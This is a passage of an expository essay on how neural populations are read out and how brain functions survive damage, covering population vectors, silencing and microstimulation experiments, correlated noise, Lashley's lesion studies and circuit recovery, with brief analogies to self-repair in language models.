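The proof explains why the method succeeds. It also means that success is only weak evidence about the readout, because the method would also work on cells that had suitable tuning but no influence on the arm. Researchers had already used the population vector to predict the direction of a moving visual stimulus from neurons in another part of the cortex.

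Georgopoulos and his co-authors tried twelve ways of weighting the cells' contributions. All twelve gave vectors that correlated significantly with the movement, with average errors from 9.8° to 34.9°. The version with the 14.6° error used firing rates from each cell's fitted cosine curve, and its closest equivalent with observed rates had an error of 16.1°. The two versions that used raw rates, without subtracting an average or rescaling, did worst.

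Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, object more generally that "there is almost never a reason to decode the stimulus explicitly". In their view, one population passes its activity to another, which represents a further quantity in the same distributed way, and no stage has to produce a single number. An eye or an arm does eventually have to move in one direction, but even then no neuron needs to calculate a vector. Georgopoulos and his co-authors suggest that each motor cortex cell drives a particular combination of muscles, and that the arm's movement results from all those muscles acting together. The vector addition could then take place largely in the limb.

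The population vector is also not the most accurate readout. It ignores how noisy each cell's firing is. Pouget and his co-authors compared it with two statistical methods on a model of the cricket's wind-detecting system, in which four neurons signal the direction of an air current. One method finds the wind direction most likely to have produced the observed firing, and the other also uses prior knowledge about which directions are common. Both methods were slightly more accurate on average than the population vector, though all three located the wind to within a few degrees. The advantage is usually larger in populations whose preferred values are spread densely and evenly, as in much of the mammalian cortex. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006) similarly describe both the population vector and the simpler rule of following the most active cells as suboptimal under most conditions of interest.

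Which neurons matter can also depend on the readout. Suppose an animal has to judge whether a direction is slightly to the left or slightly to the right of 0°. The neuron tuned to 0° is useless here, because its tuning curve is flat at the peak and its rate is the same either way. The most useful neurons are those whose rates change steeply at 0° relative to their noise. In the eight-neuron example, the neurons tuned to 90° and 270° have the steepest curves at 0°, although both have zero weight in the population vector for a movement at 0°.

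Neurons also sometimes carry a signal that seems to have no effect on perception. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, give an example from depth vision. When an experimenter reverses the contrast of one eye's image relative to the other's, neurons in visual cortex still respond selectively to the offset between the images, but the viewer sees no coherent depth. To find out which readout the brain uses, a researcher therefore has to change the neurons' activity and observe the effect on behaviour.

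### Silencing part of the superior colliculus

Lee, Rohrer and Sparks did this in 1988 with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. Its deeper layers help to start and control saccades, the fast eye movements that shift gaze. Each neuron in these layers fires most before saccades of a particular direction and size, but its tuning is coarse, so a large population is active before every saccade.

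There were two main proposals for how this activity determines where the eyes land. In vector summation, each active neuron adds a small movement of its own, in proportion to its firing, and the saccade is the total. In vector averaging, the saccade is that total divided by the overall activity. A third possibility was a winner-take-all readout, in which later stages follow only the most active cells.

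All three can produce the same saccade in a healthy brain, but they predict different errors after part of the population is silenced. Suppose a saccade of 10° to the right involves three groups of neurons that prefer rightward saccades of 8°, 10° and 12°. The middle group is twice as active as each of the others. The table shows how far the eyes would move if one group were silenced.

| Group silenced | Summation | Averaging | Winner-take-all |
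|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| 8° | 8° | 10.7° | 10° |
| 10° | 5° | 10° | 8° or 12° |
| 12° | 7° | 9.3° | 10° |

Under summation, losing any group makes the saccade fall short, and losing the most active group shortens it the most. Under averaging, the eyes land too far from the silenced group's preferred point, so they overshoot when the 8° group is lost and undershoot when the 12° group is lost. A saccade to the silenced group's preferred point should still be accurate, but it should be slower if the amount of activity also sets the speed of the eyes. Under winner-take-all, losing a less active group has no effect.

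Lee, Rohrer and Sparks used the local anaesthetic lidocaine to silence a small part of the active population in monkeys, and the resulting errors were those expected from averaging. Saccades to the point that the silenced site coded best remained accurate but became slower, while saccades to surrounding points missed in the direction away from that point.

The direction and size of the errors distinguish all three readouts. This is an advantage of eye movements over the reaching example, where dividing the sum by the total activity would have changed only the length of the vector. Testing only whether the monkeys could still look at a target would have revealed very little, since in most cases they still looked roughly in the right place. Measuring only the accuracy of the saccade that each site coded best would have made the site seem irrelevant to the movement for which it was most active.

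The result rules out simple summation and a readout that follows only the most active cells, but it doesn't prove that any circuit performs a division. The eyes could land where averaging predicts without one if each spike moved them by a small amount and the saccade stopped after a fixed total number of spikes. If some neurons were silent, the others would supply the missing spikes, but the saccade would take longer because spikes would arrive more slowly. This fits other evidence that saccades are slower when firing in the colliculus is low, which an averaging rule that determines only the end point would not explain.

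### Stimulating neurons in a visual area

Researchers can also add activity to a population through microstimulation, in which they pass a weak current through a fine electrode to make nearby neurons fire. They have often used it in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex whose neurons respond to moving objects. According to *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, tuning curves in MT are typically about 90° wide at half their height. Neurons with similar preferred directions lie close together, so an electrode can activate a group that mostly signals one direction.

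Born and Bradley (2005), in *Structure and Function of Area MT*, explain the logic of these experiments. The monkey watches something move in one direction while an electrical current activates neurons that prefer another, so the population has two peaks of activity. If perception follows the highest peak, the monkey should report one of these two directions. If it depends on the whole population, the monkey should report a direction in between.

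Averaging and summation also predict different speeds. Suppose the two signals are at right angles and each corresponds to a speed of 10° per second. Both rules give a direction halfway between them, but summation gives a speed of 14° per second and averaging gives 7°.

In 1997, William Newsome's laboratory used the monkeys' eye movements to estimate the speed and direction they perceived. In smooth pursuit, when the eyes follow a moving target, averaging fitted 55 of 122 experiments and summation fitted only 6. For saccades towards the target, averaging fitted 70 and summation fitted 2. Where the current added a usable signal, averaging therefore fitted far more experiments than summation did. But in 47 of the pursuit experiments the current seemed only to impair the processing of motion, and in 14 it had no effect, so averaging accounted for fewer than half of the pursuit results.

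Nichols and Newsome (2002), in *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*, let monkeys report any direction instead of choosing between two. Neurons with widely different preferred directions jointly influenced the report, as they would under averaging, but those with nearly opposite preferred directions seemed to compete, as they would under winner-take-all.

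The nearly opposite case is harder to interpret than the others because the two rules make similar predictions. Two exactly opposite signals of unequal strength partly cancel, leaving a signal in the direction of the stronger one, so a vector average would also favour the stronger signal. Born and Bradley raise the separate concern that a monkey might see two directions at once and deliberately report the midpoint, although they knew of no evidence that this happened.

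The newest of these experiments suggests that the rule varies between brain areas. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to report a direction of motion by looking at a point on a ring. The reward depended on accuracy but was larger for some parts of the ring than others, so the monkeys had to combine what they saw with the reward they expected. The experimenters stimulated 50 sites in MT and 33 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain involved in decisions.

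Stimulating MT moved the monkeys' reports to directions between the visual motion and the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. Stimulating prefrontal cortex split the reports into two clusters, one at the direction of the visual motion and the other at the direction of the stimulated site, with none in between. This split is visible only in the full distribution of reports. If half the reports were at 0° and half at 90°, their mean would be 45°, which is also what averaging predicts.

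Ruff and colleagues weakened the visual motion to test whether the areas differed simply because the current was stronger relative to the visual signal in one of them. The difference remained. In MT, the reports shifted further towards the stimulated direction, while in prefrontal cortex the monkeys chose that direction more often. In the main experiment, MT stimulation always produced averaging, but when every part of the ring earned the same reward, it occasionally produced winner-take-all reports for directions more than 150° apart. The readout therefore depends on the task as well as the area, so a result from one task may not hold in another.

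Microstimulation is also a crude imitation of normal activity. The circuit model in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* assumes that the current excites a much narrower range of MT neurons than a moving stimulus does and also triggers inhibition of others. The microstimulation experiments show how the brain combines a natural pattern with an artificial one, which may differ from how it combines the parts of a natural pattern. The colliculus experiment has the opposite limitation, since it only removed activity. Both methods gave evidence of averaging, which is somewhat reassuring.

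### Noise that neurons share

Adding neurons to a sum or an average makes the output more reliable if their random fluctuations tend to cancel. When monkeys had to tell which of two opposite directions a noisy pattern of dots was moving in, most single MT neurons were at least as sensitive as the whole animal. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome proposed that the animal did not do much better than one of its neurons because the neurons' noise is correlated. If many neurons fire a little too much on the same trial, averaging them cannot remove the error.

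The effect is large even when the correlation is weak. If *N* neurons each have noise with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

1/*N* + ρ(*N* − 1)/*N*

When ρ is zero, only 1/*N* remains, and the variance falls towards zero as neurons are added. Otherwise it can never fall below ρ.

| Neurons | Variance if independent | Variance if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
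| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

When the neurons' noise has a correlation of 0.1, a thousand neurons are barely better than a hundred, and no number of them can do better than ten independent ones. Born and Bradley cite a computational analysis that estimated that the monkeys' decisions drew on roughly 70 to 100 neurons. Its possible explanations for why so many sensitive neurons helped the animal so little included correlated noise, noise at later stages of the decision, and the inclusion of less sensitive neurons in the pool.

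The explanation applies only to some tasks. In the dot experiment, the directions were far apart and the difficulty came from noise in the stimulus. When monkeys had to distinguish very similar directions in a stimulus without noise, the best single neurons were two to three times less sensitive than the animal. The brain must have combined signals from many neurons for that task and given more weight to the most sensitive ones.

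Correlated noise is not always harmful. In the eight-neuron example, if every neuron fires one unit too much, the extra votes point evenly in all directions and cancel. But suppose the neuron tuned to 90° fires 0.1 too much, the one tuned to 270° fires 0.1 too little, and the others change in proportion to the sine of their preferred directions. The resulting activity is almost exactly the pattern for a movement at about 6° instead of 0°. No readout could correct the error, because nothing in the activity distinguishes it from a real change in direction. Even a thousand neurons for each direction would not help if they all shared the same fluctuation.

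In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) looked for noise of this kind in the primary visual cortex of four mice. They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once while the mice watched moving stripes. They then measured Fisher information, which reflects how well the activity distinguishes two directions and adds up across independent neurons. The information grew more and more slowly as they included more neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise but leaves each cell's own responses unchanged, the information grew linearly.

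They described the growth with the formula

1/*I*(*N*) = 1/(*cN*) + 1/*I*(∞)

where *I*(*N*) is the information in *N* neurons, *c* is what each neuron would add without a limit, and *I*(∞) is the ceiling. From this they estimated that tens of thousands of neurons carry 95% of the information about direction, out of the hundreds of thousands in the area. The formula also implies that reaching 95% of the ceiling takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching half of it. Kafashan and colleagues stress that most neurons do carry information about the stimulus. Only a fraction of them are needed because they carry much of the same information.

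Researchers now dispute whether there is a ceiling on the information a population can carry. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of about 20,000 neurons in each of five mice as they watched stripes at slightly different angles. They found that the largest shared fluctuations overlap with the signal, but not closely enough to cap the information. Each additional neuron adds less than the one before, but the total keeps growing. In one mouse, the information rose roughly with the square root of the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons would carry about 3.3 times as much.

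This disagreement affects how many neurons a population can lose while keeping most of its information. If the 2021 estimate is right, a small fraction of the neurons in the area could supply nearly all the information. If the growth that Moosavi and colleagues found in that mouse holds for the whole area, keeping 95% of the information would require about 90% of the neurons, and a quarter of them would keep only half. Their recordings include far more cells, and their analysis makes weaker assumptions about how the noise scales, which favours their conclusion. But both predictions extrapolate beyond the recorded neurons, and the two groups used different stimuli.

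Information can also level off for reasons other than shared noise. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) reports that information levels off with population size in the visual cortex and hippocampus of mice and in the retina of salamanders, although its model treats each neuron's noise as independent. The paper measures mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty about the stimulus. For eight equally likely directions, that limit is 3 bits, so once a population identifies the direction almost perfectly, more neurons add almost no information. Fisher information has no such limit, because it measures how finely a population can distinguish similar stimuli.

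Shared noise may even help downstream neurons receive information. A neuron with many inputs is more likely to fire when they arrive together. *Theory of enhanced-by-coincidence neural information transmission* (2025) shows that correlations which reduce the information in a population can still increase the amount that reaches downstream neurons, because they make the inputs coincide more often. The information an experimenter can extract from a population is therefore only an upper limit on what its readout receives, and removing neurons could change the two by different amounts.

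## Why do some brain functions survive the loss of many neurons?

A population vector hardly moves when a large population loses a few neurons, even if nothing else changes, because the remaining neurons' contributions still add up to almost the same direction. A behaviour can also survive because the rest of the brain reacts to the loss. Intact circuits may correct the disturbance within about a second, using information they still hold, or the surviving neurons may change their responses over days until the group again does what it did before.

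A researcher who tests an animal only once, several weeks after the damage, can't tell these explanations apart, because the animal performs normally in every case. The explanations differ in how long the deficit lasts. If enough contributing neurons remain, there is little or no deficit even at the start. Fast correction leaves a deficit almost too brief to measure in behaviour, while slow reorganisation leaves one that lasts for days.

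### Lashley's rats

The best-known evidence that behaviour tolerates brain damage comes from *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) by the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who was looking for where the brain stores a learned habit. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes his experiments, in which rats learned mazes of three levels of difficulty and Lashley removed different amounts of cortex from different places. The location of the damage generally made little difference, while its size mattered much more, especially in the difficult mazes.

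Lashley drew two principles from this. Equipotentiality means any intact part of a region can take over what a destroyed part did. Mass action means performance falls in proportion to the amount of tissue destroyed, wherever it was.

*Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) describes how Lashley tested rats on the hardest maze. The rats ran it five times a day until they had made ten perfect runs in a row. After a ten-day break they relearned it to the same standard, and then Lashley destroyed part of their cortex. Ten days later they had up to 150 runs to relearn it. Lashley reported that no rat with less than 10% of its cortex destroyed showed significant loss of the habit, and that serious loss was rare below 15%.

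This looks like spare capacity, but the experiment's design can't establish that. Some of the rats' brains may have reorganised during the ten days of recovery before the test, or during the test itself, which consisted of retraining.

Thomas also found that the location of the damage mattered more than Lashley had thought. In the reanalysis, Thomas grouped the rats with smaller lesions by the size and location of the damage, and compared their errors before and after surgery.

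| Cortex destroyed | Rats | Main location | Errors after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–4.9% | 5 | Parieto-occipital | No significant change |
| 6.1–8.7% | 5 | Mostly elsewhere | Fewer |
| 9.7–11.0% | 5 | Parieto-occipital | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | 5 | Parieto-occipital | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | 4 | Parietal with frontal or temporal | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | 4 | Little or no parieto-occipital | No significant change |

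Among the rats that lost 11.6% to 14.9% of their cortex, those with parietal damage got worse and the others did not. Some of Lashley's rats had lost as much as 31% and still made few errors, and most of their parietal region was intact. Lashley noticed this but dismissed it, because many rats that lost the habit had also kept that region. Thomas replies that a region can matter more than others without being the only one that matters.

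The groups are very small, though. With four scores before surgery and four after, a change could count as significant only if at most one of the 16 possible before-and-after pairs went in the opposite direction from the rest. The lack of a significant change in the last group is therefore weak evidence that those rats were unharmed. The first row also shows that lesion size matters within the parieto-occipital region, since small lesions there had no measurable effect.

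A more basic objection is that a maze habit probably consists of many separate associations in different parts of the brain, since a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and hearing. Suppose each of these four senses depends on a separate tenth of the cortex, and losing any one sense adds five errors. Destroying any two of these areas would then add ten errors. The number of errors would depend on how many areas were destroyed and not on which ones, even though no area can do another's work. Mass action can therefore hold where equipotentiality is false.

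If this is how the rats managed, their tolerance of damage was a case of degeneracy, and rats with different damage should perform differently once the maze changes. In the dark, a rat that had been relying on its visual areas should do much worse than one that had been relying on touch. Darkness would affect both rats equally if the remaining tissue were interchangeable. W. W. Norton also mentions a rival proposal, that the brain stores each memory in several places and adds more as the memory becomes better established. That would be much closer to redundancy than to degeneracy, and error counts from an ordinary maze don't distinguish the two.

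The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated Lashley's experiments in 1931 and, according to Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, questioned whether maze learning and statistics could test an animal's intelligence at all. Even if they can, a count of wrong turns doesn't show how the rat found its way.

### Correction within a second or so

To see a circuit correct itself, an experimenter has to disturb it briefly and record what happens next. Li, Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann did this in 2016 in the premotor cortex of mice, a region involved in planning movements. In their task, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits, and then licks left or right for water. During the wait, many premotor neurons fire at different rates depending on which way the mouse is about to lick. This preparatory activity maintains the decision until the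 mouse licks.

Li and colleagues used light to silence the premotor cortex in one hemisphere while a mouse waited to move. When they stopped, the activity that drives the coming movement quickly returned. When they silenced both hemispheres, the difference in activity between left and right trials did not return. After they cut the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, each hemisphere could maintain its preparatory activity without the other.

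The last two results are consistent because a hemisphere can maintain a plan alone, but a silenced one needs the other to recover the plan it lost. We can represent a plan to lick right as +1, a plan to lick left as −1 and no plan as 0. If both hemispheres are at +1 and the experimenter resets one to 0, the other is still at +1 and can restore the plan. If both are at 0, neither has any information about which way the mouse had meant to lick. Cutting the connection resets neither side, so both stay at +1.

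This rules out the simplest version of spare capacity, in which the remaining neurons carry on and the silenced ones contribute nothing further. It also rules out slow reorganisation, since the whole trial lasts only a few seconds, so the correction uses existing connections.

The network also recovered selectively, restoring the activity that mattered for the coming movement without necessarily returning every neuron to its earlier rate. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, 14 and 6 spikes per second have the same effect as 10 and 10. A circuit could correct an error in the sum without correcting an error in the difference. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* describes a model of cortex and thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), which removes errors that would alter the coming movement and leaves others. According to the paper, this is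 consistent with the mouse results. A researcher who checked whether single neurons had recovered could therefore underestimate how well the circuit had recovered.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres at once and found that not all mice recover. Normally, activity in either hemisphere predicted the direction of the lick. In many mice, each hemisphere kept its preparatory activity while the other was silenced. But in some, when the left hemisphere was silenced, activity in the right no longer differed between left and right trials, whereas silencing the right hemisphere had little effect on the left.

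These differences determined how well a mouse withstood the silencing. Across 79 sessions, firing at the end of the delay differed between the two kinds of trial by an average of 2.24 spikes per second with silencing and 2.87 without. The mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials with silencing and 83.9% without. Recovery was strongest in sessions where each hemisphere could maintain its activity without the other. In sessions where one hemisphere drove the other and the experimenters silenced the driving hemisphere, the activity did not recover.

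Duplicate information was therefore not enough. Both hemispheres held the choice in all these mice, but a second copy is of little use if damage to the first spreads to it. Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the connection between the hemispheres must depend on the state of each. It has to block input from a disturbed hemisphere to an intact one, and then carry input from the intact hemisphere back to the disturbed one. Mice with stronger gating of this kind also performed better when neither hemisphere was disturbed.

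Training can change which hemisphere is the driver. The mice felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became the driver. So even a function that occupies matching areas on both sides can depend more on one of them.

### Reorganisation over days

In *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025) tracked individual neurons during a slower recovery. They made neurons in the auditory cortex of mice produce a protein that glows when a cell is active, and imaged the same cells repeatedly over two weeks. In each session the mice heard 34 short sounds, ten times each. Only about 10% to 14% of the neurons responded to at least one sound.

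Even in undisturbed mice, which neurons responded, and to which sounds, kept changing. The similarities between the responses to different sounds were much more stable. Noda and colleagues measured these similarities by correlating the population activity evoked by each pair of sounds, and they call the resulting table a representational map. This map can stay the same while its neurons change, because the correlation between two patterns does not depend on which neuron contributes which activity. If two neurons exchange roles completely, every sound evokes a new pattern, but the correlation between any two patterns is unchanged.

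On the sixth day, the experimenters used a laser to destroy about 34 strongly responsive neurons in each of ten mice. They left those cells out of the analysis on all days, so any change in the map had to come from the surviving neurons. The next day, the surviving neurons responded less consistently to repeats of the same sound, and their responses to different sounds were less correlated. Within three days of the damage, the map was back to normal. In ten other mice, the experimenters destroyed a similar number of unresponsive neurons and the map barely changed, so stray damage from the laser probably did not cause the disturbance.

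The recovery came mainly from previously unresponsive neurons, many of which developed tuning similar to that of the strongly responsive population before the damage. The neurons that had responded before the damage did not bring about the recovery, since more of them than usual stopped responding and the group's tuning stayed narrower than before. Most of the change occurred within about 200 micrometres of the destroyed cells.

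Noda and colleagues tested whether these changes in single cells were enough to explain the recovery. They shuffled the neurons between mice and between imaging planes, which preserved each cell's tuning but broke up the local groups. The map did not recover in the shuffled data, so the recovery must depend partly on how the tuning of nearby cells is related. Consistent with this, strongly responsive cells with very similar tuning became more common in the days after the damage.

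In six further mice, the experimenters targeted inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells and make up about 10% of the local population. This disturbed the map again, but for more than five days. Responses mainly became less consistent from one presentation to the next, while tuning changed little. The effect of losing a given number of neurons can therefore depend on their type.

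Noda and colleagues conclude that redundancy does not explain the map's stability, since destroying only about 3% of the imaged neurons disturbed it. They argue that the cortex actively maintains the map, much as the body maintains its temperature. The map is less fragile than the 3% figure suggests, because so few neurons respond to sound that 3% of all the imaged cells is roughly a quarter of the responsive ones. However, the experimenters left the cells between their imaging planes untouched, so the whole local network lost less than a quarter of its responsive cells. The result shows that the network did not have enough spare capacity to absorb this loss, but not how much it had.

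The case for active maintenance is good but incomplete. Random drift in tuning might also have repaired the map eventually, but drift alone would not explain why the changes followed the loss of responsive cells in particular. However, tuning drifted at similar rates after both kinds of damage, even though the recovery times differed. Noda and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what detects the error or triggers the repair. They raise the possibility that inhibition normally silences some neurons that could respond, and that the damage gradually removes this inhibition.

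Earlier work had linked the map to how mice generalise from one sound to another, but the mice in this experiment only listened to sounds, so it also did not test whether they heard them differently the day after the damage.

Eye movements provide better evidence for slow recovery of behaviour. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports an experiment that used light to silence a motor area in one hemisphere, day after day. On the first day, this severely impaired eye movements towards the opposite side. On later days, the same silencing had little effect, and more neurons in the other hemisphere had begun to respond to movements in the affected direction. Silencing that hemisphere as well brought the impairment back.

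This final step, which Noda's experiment lacks, shows that the new activity supported the recovered movement. It also shows that the brain can reorganise without the inflammation and scarring that follow a physical lesion. The other hemisphere compensated, as it did in the premotor experiments, but this took days because its neurons first had to change.

The brain can compensate less well for a second injury than for the first. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* describes a small experiment on macaques with damage to part of the left frontal cortex. The animals did worse on a task that required them to match a sample after a delay, but improved after about eight weeks. They recovered only weakly after a second lesion on the other side. Compensation also depends on age. W. W. Norton reports that young children with extensive damage to the left hemisphere regularly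 acquired language normally, even when the damage had destroyed areas that adults usually depend on for language.

### Functions that depend on a small area

Many functions do not survive even limited damage. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports an experiment that used light to briefly silence different parts of the cortex as mice were about to make a trained movement. Only silencing the forelimb motor cortex on the side opposite the moving limb had an effect. The experimenters used the light on fewer than 20% of trials so the mice would have little chance to compensate. In people, strokes in motor areas are especially disabling.

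Lashley and Wiley wrote in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that some abilities had an all-or-nothing relation to one area, while others declined more as the damage became more extensive. The useful question about a function is therefore at which stage and for which task it is spread out.

The difference depends partly on the route a signal takes. Suppose a hundred neurons send equal signals to a single relay, which drives the muscle. Losing one of the hundred reduces the total by 1%, but losing the relay abolishes the movement. Preparatory activity seems to depend on a similar bottleneck. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, Chabrol, Blot and Mrsic-Flogel (2019) silenced the dentate nucleus, a cluster of output neurons in the cerebellum, and preparatory activity in the mouse premotor cortex fell almost at once. Their task differed from the licking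 task, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that preparatory activity may depend on a much smaller structure elsewhere, even though it can recover when half its cortical territory is silenced.

How much damage a function survives also depends on the task. Lashley's rats tolerated less damage in harder mazes, as one would expect if harder mazes require more of the available cues. Changing the task can also remove the alternatives altogether. Kolb and Whishaw (1988), in *Mass Action and Equipotentiality Reconsidered*, cite their earlier finding that rats without a cortex could no longer learn a place's location but could still learn to follow a cue. A researcher who used only the cue task would have concluded that this kind of learning doesn't need the cortex.

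A few neurons, or even one, can sometimes influence behaviour. In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the cortical area that receives touch signals from the whiskers. When they then made single neurons there fire short bursts, the rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation, although on average the extra spikes produced a response in only about 5% of trials. Noda and colleagues cite several later experiments in which manipulating a small number of neurons changed activity or behaviour as evidence against the idea that cortical activity is inherently robust.

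But a neuron can influence an output without being necessary for it. Similarly, one more vote can decide a nearly tied election but not one that stands at 8 to 3. Houweling and Brecht had trained their rats to detect very weak signals, and they added spikes when little else was happening, which is close to a tie. Destroying the same neuron while the rat was touching something with all its whiskers would probably have had no visible effect.

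## What can be inferred when removing a part does, or does not, change behaviour?

The single-removal test can mislead whether or not the behaviour changes. If silencing part of an animal's brain stops a behaviour, the silencing may have disturbed another part that produces it. If the behaviour continues, other parts may have taken over the silenced part's role.

### Skills that silencing disrupts and lesions spare

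Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat develops its own precise sequence of paw movements for this, and earlier experiments had shown that rats keep the skill after losing their motor cortex. But injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw, severely disrupted their timing and movements, although the drug affected a much smaller volume than the earlier lesions had destroyed. Even the rat given the weakest dose lost the skill. The researchers later destroyed that rat's motor cortex, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before.

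Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the presses, even though the light was too weak to make a resting rat move. Motor cortex sends signals to deeper structures that also help to control movement. Otchy and colleagues suspected that these structures can produce the learned movements by themselves, but that a sudden change in their input disrupts them. Too little is known about the circuits behind this skill to check the explanation in rats, so they turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are well mapped.

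A region called HVC controls the timing of a finch's courtship song and receives excitatory signals from another region, Nif. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. The birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. In five other birds, the researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, so the abnormal songs were probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

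To follow the recovery, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity fell at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose HVC contains a chain of neurons, each of which receives 8 units of excitation from the previous neuron and 4 from Nif, and fires when it receives at least 10. Without Nif, each neuron receives only 8, so the activity and the song stop. If the neurons respond to their low activity by lowering their threshold to 7, the chain works again. Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC on this principle. Their simulation predicted that songs would at first slow down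 and often end early, and the lesioned birds' songs did both. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could also explain the recovery.

Relearning is unlikely to explain the recovery, because the rats had not practised between the surgery and the test, and the birds with Nif destroyed on both sides had not sung. Each animal still recovered its own version of the skill, so the details must have survived outside the lost area.

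Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour requires its activity but the area supplies no essential information. An instructive area supplies information or computation not available elsewhere. The twelve neurons in Yavuz's language model seem to play a similar role to a permissive area, because their steady signal mattered although it seemed to carry no information about the particular city. Under these definitions, an area that held one of two complete copies of the song would not count as instructive, because the other copy would be available. The birds' recovery shows that they could sing without Nif, but not whether Nif also held information about the song.

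The result can also depend on how long researchers wait before measuring behaviour. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds in which experimenters permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the originals again. Even after the songs recovered, single neurons in HVC fired less than normal while the lights were off. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, permanent damage to one area can also make others degenerate, so even a lasting deficit may come from an area that wasn't lesioned.

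Hu and colleagues compare the songbird experiment to self-repair in language models, and use it to distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Silencing Nif shows that singing depends on it in some way. To establish Nif's role, a researcher has to propose what operation it performs and predict which later activity should change, and when.

In *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, Frisch (2014) recounts how Kurt Goldstein, who began treating brain-injured soldiers in 1915, came to doubt that a symptom reveals the loss of a single function. A patient who cannot name a picture when asked might still say the word in conversation, or while praying or swearing, so a naming test alone would wrongly suggest that the patient had lost the word.

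### A decision area that seemed unnecessary

A behaviour can also survive the loss of an area that normally contributes to it. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey's parietal cortex, has been a difficult case. In a common experiment, a monkey watches moving dots, decides which of two directions most are moving in, and reports its decision by looking at one of two targets. Many LIP neurons gradually raise or lower their firing as evidence accumulates, as expected if they made the decision.

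Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with MT, the motion area that featured in the microstimulation experiments. They first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same. This measure, called choice probability, is 0.5 at chance, and it averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. They then silenced each area with muscimol. Silencing MT reduced two monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5% over six sessions, but silencing LIP reduced it by only 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant.

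The drug had clearly worked. Recordings confirmed that the neurons were silent, and when the monkeys could choose freely between two remembered targets, their choices shifted away from the affected side by about 9%. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. Placing both targets on the affected side, which should limit help from the other hemisphere, made no difference either. They concluded that LIP is not critical for these decisions, but accepted that it might contribute alongside other areas that make it unnecessary.

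Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, did find an effect, but it was temporary. They mapped the relevant neurons in LIP and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The silenced neurons stayed silent throughout each session, so other neurons must have compensated.

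A fading effect is easy to miss in an average. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero over 500 trials, it averages 18 points over the first 100 trials but only 5 over a session of 1,000.

This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Katz and colleagues had specifically looked for changes within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP intact to compensate sooner. They used a designer receptor instead of muscimol in their fourth monkey, and higher doses of the drug that activates the receptor produced a larger bias. That fits their explanation, although Katz and colleagues found no relation between dose and performance. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the moving elements in the earlier experiment were so conspicuous that the monkeys may not have needed to accumulate evidence.

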